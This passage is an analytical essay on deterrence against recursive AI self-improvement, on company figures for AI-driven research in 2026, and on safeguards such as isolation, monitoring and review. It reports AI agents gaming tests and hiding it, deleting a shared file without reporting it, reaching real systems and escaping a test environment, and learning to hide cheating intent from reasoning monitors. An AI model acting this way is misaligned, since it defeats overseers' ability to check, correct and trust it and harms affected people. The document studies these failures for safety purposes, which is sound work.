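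### Two weeks, six months or two years

Abecassis doubted that a recursion would leave rivals enough time. He wrote that some people find it plausible that a recursion could go too fast for anyone to identify it and respond, and that waiting for one to begin is about as late as a state could react. He did not say how long a recursion might take, but Hendrycks and Khoja took him to mean days to weeks, and answered that most projections give months to years.

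The table tests this answer against three invented response times. In the first, the attacker has excellent intelligence and its leaders have approved the attack in advance. In the second, analysts need two months to recognise the recursion and leaders take another month to decide. In the third, the evidence is ambiguous and the government argues about it.

| Response | Detect | Decide | Act | Two-week recursion | Six-month recursion | Two-year recursion |
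|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | 7 days | 2 days | 1 day | 4 days to spare | 25 weeks to spare | 103 weeks to spare |
| Ordinary crisis | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 12 weeks late | 12 weeks to spare | 90 weeks to spare |
| Disputed evidence | 20 weeks | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 30 weeks late | 6 weeks late | 72 weeks to spare |

If a recursion takes two weeks, only the first response can arrive in time, and there is no time to check the evidence or escalate in steps. States that expected such speed would have to keep attacks ready and leave the decision to a few officials or to software. This is close to the hair trigger that the RAND researchers feared. If the recursion takes two years, even a slow and quarrelsome government has time to try several measures and see how the rival reacts.

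The six-month case is the hardest to judge. An ordinary response arrives with 12 weeks left, enough for perhaps two further six-week steps. But the deadline probably comes before superintelligence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence may not work on a capable AI that has escaped human control, since it could copy itself, secure its own computing power and ignore threats of punishment. If such an escape became possible halfway through the six months, the ordinary response would be a week late.

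The calculation counts time from the beginning of the recursion, but analysts abroad may not notice anything unusual until well into it, because most of the visible progress in an accelerating recursion comes near the end.

Deterrence is meant to discourage a government from starting the project. But a government that expects to finish in two weeks has little reason to fear a rival that needs fourteen weeks to respond, so the threat is weakest against the leaders who are most confident of a quick victory.

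If the projections are right, Hendrycks and Khoja have answered the claim that a recursion would necessarily be too fast to stop. But they have not shown that a foreign government could recognise one within a few months, and an average of projections cannot rule out a much faster recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence to serve as the line, greater transparency could let states commit to earlier lines. Abecassis wants to go further and limit advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres. A rival could monitor those limits more easily and would have more time to react, but countries would have to forgo or delay some benefits of AI unrelated to a recursion. On this point, the two sides disagree more about how early states should threaten force than about whether they should.

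### Iran as a test, and the debate in 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison with Iran is discouraging for anybody who hopes for clear evidence. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. President Trump later said publicly that she was wrong. Just Security's *Why War?* recounts that Gabbard then changed her assessment in June, hours before American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites, saying that Iran could produce weapons "within weeks". American intelligence had studied Iran's programme for decades, and the programme's central ingredient was a physical material. Analysts would know much less about a new method of AI research.

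*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes how Iran also at first treated its ability to build a bomb quickly as leverage over its adversaries, although the same ability carried the risk of a preventive attack. A state could similarly gather the chips, models and software for a recursion, keep people nominally in charge, and let its rivals know that it could remove those people within a day. A threat to attack only once the recursion had begun would permit all of that preparation.

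Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps, and were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres.

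Wildeford and Delaney had written a year earlier that people regarded missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. That taboo now looks weaker, and Iran's strikes support the claim that data centres are hard to protect. But the strikes are weak evidence for MAIM as a whole, because Iran was already at war, neither country it hit has nuclear weapons, and knocking a bank's website offline is much easier than ending a well-funded research project that can move its work elsewhere.

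In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They thought leaders would probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they noted that the United States had risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and thought a state might do so again if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. On this view, an attack is most likely in the case MAIM is about, provided that the evidence is clear, and states might leave an ambiguous recursion unchallenged.

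Others would replace the threats altogether. After Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, Mazarr proposed a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. They would also gather better intelligence, keep roughly level in AI development, and prepare their societies for accidents and attacks. Frelinger and Mueller's rideout strategy also relies on resilience.

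Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, through many small advances, so that neither side gets a sudden chance to dominate and no single advance is worth a war. Mazarr also wants to hide, disperse and harden AI facilities against attack, which is almost the opposite of what MAIM requires. Doing so would make an accidental war less likely, but it would also remove the last outside means of stopping a recursion that its own developers could no longer correct.

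A state with a lead might instead try to convince its rivals that it would not abuse its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which the leading state sends a signal and the rival decides whether to attack before the leader obtains decisive power. An aggressive leader would like to send the same reassuring signal as a peaceful one, so a signal could persuade the rival only if an aggressive leader would lose too much by imitating it, for instance by giving up weapons it would need for conquest. Even a leader that convinced its rivals would have addressed only half of the fear behind MAIM, because its good intentions would not protect anyone from an AI it could not control.

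## How much AI research AI was doing by late 2026

A government that wanted to know whether an American company's AI had begun designing its own successors could start with the company's publications. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released figures on how much of their research AI was doing, and Anthropic also let METR's evaluators work inside the company for eleven weeks. *When AI Builds AI*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that outsiders depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies choose what to count, and the things that are easiest to count are poor measures of research progress.

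### Code, running time and money

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes, which was 80 per cent in June 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). The share was above 90 per cent in September, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the same filing, Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

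Nobody at Anthropic suggests that research there goes 45 times faster. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. For example, an engineer who used to write a rough script to plot a result might now have an agent write a polished, single-use tool for the same plot.

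Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer the speed of Anthropic's researchers from the company's code output, in a personal essay whose conclusion some METR colleagues dispute. Part of the discussion considered a case in which researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could finish twice as many projects, so they would write at most twice as much code. These assumptions rule out a 45-fold rise. Either AI has sped up the other half of the job as well, or engineers are writing a lot of code they would once have done without. Both are probably true, but the code figure isn't enough to determine how much each contributes. One reader of Kwa's essay described the second possibility from experience in product development, where easier coding let a team test more ideas but good ideas turned up about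 as often as before.

By OpenAI's count, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time (24.8 hours) for every day of human work in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns against reading the August figure as three days of research done in one. Many agents run at once, and the total includes time they spend on approaches that fail.

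Spending has risen even faster than running time. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices in mid-August, and $2,400 a day by the time of the company's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. These sums suggest that researchers find the agents useful, although the researchers don't pay for this use themselves.

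The number of experiments per researcher is a more relevant measure. At OpenAI it reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI also points out that all such counts have a limit, because as AI takes over the easily automated tasks, people spend more of their time on the remaining ones, which increasingly determine how fast the work goes.

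### Which tasks AI leads or finishes

Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both estimates were based on ratings by Anthropic's own models and were an attempt to measure responsibility rather than volume of work.

Anthropic used Claude to judge how much Claude contributes, which leaves some doubt about the result. Epoch AI found in November that models tended to prefer their own output to better human work, and Claude may overrate its own contribution in the same way. The rise since February is harder to dismiss than the level, because a constant bias would have inflated the figures for both months. Anthropic says it plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

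The figure is also a limited guide to how much faster research became. If the part that Claude led took no time and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would go only about 35 per cent faster. But Anthropic's staff also use Claude on the work they lead themselves, so the total gain could be much larger.

OpenAI asks whether agents finish what researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results from the November study:

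| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that lets a finished model answer users. Monitoring is one way people keep training runs under control, so agents did best at a form of oversight, though they still failed at it about one time in five.

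These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, which presumably excludes those they expected an agent to fail. In OpenAI's September analysis, agents produced more of every category of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The time a person would need is also an estimate.

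A 46 per cent success rate on these tasks would not let agents do 46 per cent of a project. If a project consists of ten such tasks, each depending on the one before, and nobody corrects failures, agents' chance of completing it is 0.46^10, or about 1 in 2,400. Even at a 79 per cent success rate, it is only about 1 in 10. Agents can do much better if they notice failures and try again, so their ability to recognise bad work matters more than their average success rate when AI designs its own successors.

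OpenAI also reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 because people were asking agents instead, and one team has stopped holding office hours. This is a routine use of AI in research, but it removes a delay that every researcher used to face.

### Whether AI can choose the next experiment

Agents that run experiments well could still waste most of a company's chips by choosing the wrong experiments. Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and asking it what to do next. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

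Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) compared AI models with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The AI designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that differences in coding skill would not affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held throughout, the models of that December were about a quarter as efficient as the best expert attempts.

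If AI can learn as much from one experiment as the best human researchers learn from two, it can learn twice as much with the same chips. That somewhat weakens the concern that compute would be a bottleneck, with a million AI researchers spending their time waiting for chips. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and measuring efficiency requires a way to score how far each attempt got, which much research lacks.

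In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI's researchers took tasks from their own jobs, gave them to six recent models and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

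On the research tasks, the graders found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. These faults would do the most damage if AI were designing its own successors. Kirgis and colleagues' graders had found similar faults in the two papers that agents wrote for them. Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so its tasks are only a rough guide to the work inside Anthropic or OpenAI. But people at those companies also have to decide which results matter and whether an argument is sound.

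The two studies are compatible. A model can be excellent at deciding which experiment will settle a defined question but mediocre at choosing the question or judging whether the answer is interesting. AI that designs its own successors needs both abilities, though a company with enough chips could perhaps make up for poor taste by testing many mediocre ideas on problems where the results are easy to score.

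### What METR found inside Anthropic

All these figures describe parts of the research process. METR tried to measure the overall result by asking how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

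The public part of METR's case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
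| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence as well | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Press reports made the finding sound broader than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good answer looks like, so it doesn't show that the models were improving twice as fast at the kind of work Epoch AI graded by hand.

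The cause of faster progress matters more than the pace, because AI can improve faster without designing its own successors. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Human researchers developed that method, and a company can benefit from introducing it only once.

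METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic is making 2 years of progress a year, measured at the earlier pace, and would make about 1.2 without AI's help. At the low end of METR's range, a pace of 1.3, AI would be adding only about a quarter of a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute as an alternative explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

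### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. Readers therefore have a table of the topics METR could and couldn't discuss.

The missing parts are the ones a sceptic would most want to see. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the full text.) The analysis of bottlenecks is also missing, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement).

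Outsiders can't fully check whether AI progress has undergone a sustained acceleration, because the case for it depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace.

The evidence in the redacted pages is inconclusive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Still, its staff had seen far more than anyone else outside Anthropic, and most of those who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely.

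Anthropic disclosed less about the speed-up from AI in its public risk report of August than in the private version. In the public report, it described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

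A government deciding whether to intervene would react quite differently to "not yet 2" than to "1.97", though both are accurate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

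### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra explains why in three steps.

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power in training and because they find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive about three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
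2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra chips for experiments, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, so between four and nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new one takes more work. After several months of this, the labour speed-up needed to sustain a doubled pace is perhaps ten times.

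Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is different from giving every researcher nine assistants. Staff at Anthropic have informally reported a similar figure of about 12.

The second step is the weakest. It assumes that labour can replace experiments to a moderate degree, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of that elasticity were 2.58 and roughly zero. If the true figure is close to zero, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace, and METR's finding would need another explanation. That finding is therefore some evidence against the strictest form of the compute bottleneck, if METR is right about the cause.

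Others have made the same conversion and got very different answers. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive, but the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this.

| Who estimated it | Speed-up of researchers needed to double overall progress |
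|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | About 8 times |
| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic | About 40 times |

A real 12-fold speed-up should have more than doubled the pace if Redwood Research is right, but fallen well short of doubling it if Anthropic was right. The staff reports and METR's estimate agree only if the true conversion is near the middle of the table, or if the staff are wrong about how much faster they work.

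They could well be wrong, because people find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without a tool they now use all day. A controlled trial, in which some developers work with AI and others without, would be a better guide, and METR used to run such trials. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) indicates that newer models probably speed developers up, but by then the trial method had become unreliable.

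### Company plans and forecasts

OpenAI has the clearest timetable of any company. In September 2026 it announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

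The first announcement seems slightly at odds with the November figures, in which agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. But OpenAI's definition allows for the kind of human help that a supervisor would expect to give a real intern. Its 2028 goal also calls for a system that works under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach it on time without starting a recursion. The company says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it shouldn't necessarily pursue a rapid version.

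Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules when the company published its September figures. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" its own policy threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

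Several forecasters now expect faster progress than OpenAI's timetable implies. In forecasts that the AI Futures Project published on 10 November 2026, every contributor thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Before this update, even the contributor with the shortest timeline had given only a 50 per cent chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. The main reason for their forecasts is the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

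Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reached a similar date by extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding.

Such extrapolations are hard to trust at the upper end. A share that rises from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months could soon reach 90 per cent, but the last tenth may be the work that Epoch AI found the models did poorly. If people keep even a tenth of the work, they limit the total speed-up to about ten times. These forecasts are also less independent than they appear, since they draw mostly on evidence from a single company.

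The Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts roughly linear progress. If that is right, Anthropic's acceleration should level off during 2027 as the gains from automating coding run out. METR did not find a bottleneck, which counts against this view, but outsiders can't see how thoroughly METR looked for one.

People who follow the subject closely have recently underestimated how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's estimate rose over the autumn, from at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 a little later. Forecasters could now overcorrect, and a single year in which the pace doubled is a short record for predicting the next.

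### The stage reached by December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were still doing mainly AI-assisted research. About a quarter of Anthropic's work had reached the next stage, in which AI leads under human direction, and OpenAI's published figures are consistent with something similar. Neither company had reported a recursion. One reason to believe them is that the evidence on judgement suggests models settled for their first attempt, which would make them poor at running a laboratory alone.

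That barrier is weaker than it sounds. A recursion is research without people, whether or not the research is any good, and a company could begin one with the models of December 2026 by no longer requiring people to approve their work. It would probably get slow progress and a lot of duplicated effort. More likely, the models would improve while busy staff approved more and more of their proposals without reading them closely. The share of work that AI leads would rise in both cases, and a government could not tell from that figure alone whether the AI had become more capable or people had stopped checking.

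## Technical safeguards for automated research and what tests in 2026 showed

Once staff approve an AI's proposals without reading them closely, control depends on safeguards that work even when few people are paying attention. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed four layers of safeguards for any project that went ahead with a recursion. The project's developers would shape each model's values and abilities, isolate it from outside networks, monitor it with software tools and other AIs, and have people review its work.

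| Layer | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Why a new generation needs it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and abilities | The model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, or has dangerous skills it doesn't need | Extra training, and some loss of useful ability | New training can bring back old faults or create new ones |
| Isolation | A faulty model reaches other computers or copies itself to them | Researchers lose easy access to outside data and software | A stronger model may find holes that earlier ones couldn't |
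| Monitoring | A model misbehaves inside the laboratory and nobody notices | Chips for the monitors, and staff time for false alarms | An old monitor may not understand what a stronger model is doing |
| Human review | The AIs all miss the same fault, or make a decision that people should make | Research slows towards human speed | Reviewers have to learn how the new model works and fails |

The safeguards are most useful together, because one may stop a fault that another missed. In 2026 researchers deliberately tested some of them and others were tested during accidents, but none was tested while an AI was designing its own successors.

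### Whether developers can train a model not to cheat

One way to test whether developers have shaped a model's habits well is to give it a chance to cheat. In this kind of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, the model exploits a flaw in the scoring to pass without doing the job properly.

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

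| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceX's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google's own models range from 8 to 63 per cent, which suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce cheating. The lowest figures are imprecise. The design implies at least 125 runs per model, so 0.8 per cent could come from a single run or a handful.

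Even a low rate of cheating adds up across many agents. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents that Anthropic ran in August had one such opportunity to cheat a day, a rate of 4.1 per cent would mean about 1,200 cheats a day, and 0.8 per cent would mean 240. Anthropic's human reviewers saw about fifty flagged conversations a week. Ordinary work probably offers fewer opportunities to cheat than a test designed to measure cheating, and many cheats would be trivial, but a few could be in the code that tests the next model.

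Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent honestly. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. In the cheating that remained, models searched the web for answers less and probed the testing equipment more.

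Cheating raised some models' pass rates to as much as five times their honest rates. A laboratory that let AIs choose the next generation by pass rate could therefore select a model that cheats more over one that does better research. It also could not rely on asking the models whether they had cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most would not admit it when asked.

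A successor could also learn worse habits than cheating. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This is a strong reason to repeat the work on values with every generation, since each one trains on new tasks, any of which may have faulty scoring.

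### How isolation failed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live.

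The mistaken belief that there was no connection may have weakened two layers of protection. People had no reason to guard a connection they thought didn't exist, and a model that treated its targets as imaginary may have been less likely to hold back.

In another test, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default. In all these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the rates are weak evidence of how the general-release models would behave.

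In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

A model may also break through technical barriers. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Developers could isolate their research agents more strictly, which would be safer, but it would slow the research because the agents need code libraries, data and many connected chips.

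One of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January 2026, but the company did not find it until August, about seven months later. Developers can go back to an older model only if they notice a fault before it spreads. If research ran ten times faster, a seven-month delay would span nearly six years of research at the current pace.

### How cheating spread among agents under review

Monitoring should shorten that delay. Some monitors check an action before an agent carries it out, and others search the records afterwards. Both work only if people switch them on. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Outside testers have also found gaps in one company's monitoring of its own agents.

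Even effective monitors may not stop AIs from learning bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents at Harvard Business School. The agents received programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that produced the answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade.

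Agents working alone rarely cheated. One common OpenAI model cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions and varied what the record contained.

| What the record showed an agent | Share that then cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat that passed at first, until an audit reversed the decision | 68% |
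| A cheat that had passed | 94% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's attempt, because the record still showed them a method that passed the faulty test. A laboratory could hide rejected work, but agents that couldn't see one another's failed approaches would repeat them.

When Vaid added one sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. Automated research would rely largely on rules of this kind, because nobody has time to judge every result by hand.

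Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. A warning was much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference in which Google DeepMind researchers placed a hundred AI agents. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others heard about the trick and adopted it. Some agents recognised it as cheating and complained, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest collapsed about half an hour after the first agent found the trick, and people read the complaints only afterwards.

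The agents had detected the fault, reported it and proposed a repair, so better detection would have added little. The conference had no one who could stop it within half an hour. A laboratory could let a complaint pause the work automatically, but then a mistaken or malicious agent could halt research at any time. The laboratory might compromise by pausing only after several unrelated agents complain, though this would add some delay.

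Some of Vaid's results are also encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had passed. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but every agent followed the rule when Vaid moved them to a second problem. In smaller experiments, cheating did carry over within a conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Restarting agents often is therefore a simple precaution, although it wouldn't help if developers trained the next model on the accepted cheats. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of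 how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

Developers can also ruin a monitor by training against it. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning and the developers rewarded the model for passing. After enough training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote that it intended to. Mowshowitz lists a related mistake by Anthropic, which had exposed its models' reasoning to grading. If this happened once in a series of AIs designing their successors, every later generation might write reassuring reasoning.

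The remaining safeguard, human review, is the slowest, and it weakens as AI improves. Piper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 that results from more capable systems are harder to interpret. Reviewers could focus on a few decisions, such as whether to train the next generation, but most of what they read about the AIs would be written by AIs.

### The share of compute spent on safeguards

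Upgrading four layers with every generation takes a lot of work. Hendrycks and colleagues propose judging whether a project is doing enough by the share of its computing power it devotes to upgrading safeguards. An advantage of this measure is that an inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether a model is honest.

To estimate roughly how much safeguards would slow research, suppose that research speed rises in proportion to the chips available. A project that would otherwise run at ten times today's pace would run at eight times if it gave a fifth of its chips to safeguards, and a decade of progress would take fifteen months instead of twelve. Giving up half the chips would still leave a fivefold speed-up, whereas leaving half of the work to people would limit the speed-up to about twofold.

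The share of chips needed to upgrade safeguards for one generation of AI may not be enough for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation gets twice as much research out of a chip as the previous generation did. If the work of upgrading safeguards also doubles, 10 per cent of the chips will always be enough. If it triples, the necessary share grows by half each time, passes 50 per cent in the fifth generation and exceeds the whole supply in the seventh. The project would then have to slow down or fall behind on safety. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

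A company could also inflate the share of resources it appears to devote to safety by relabelling ordinary work. An AI that finds bugs in training code makes training both safer and faster, so the company could count its work as either safety or ordinary development. The measure also tracks the resources used, which don't guarantee results. A project could use a third of its chips to run thousands of copies of a monitor that all miss the same problems.

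### When AIs test the safeguards on AIs

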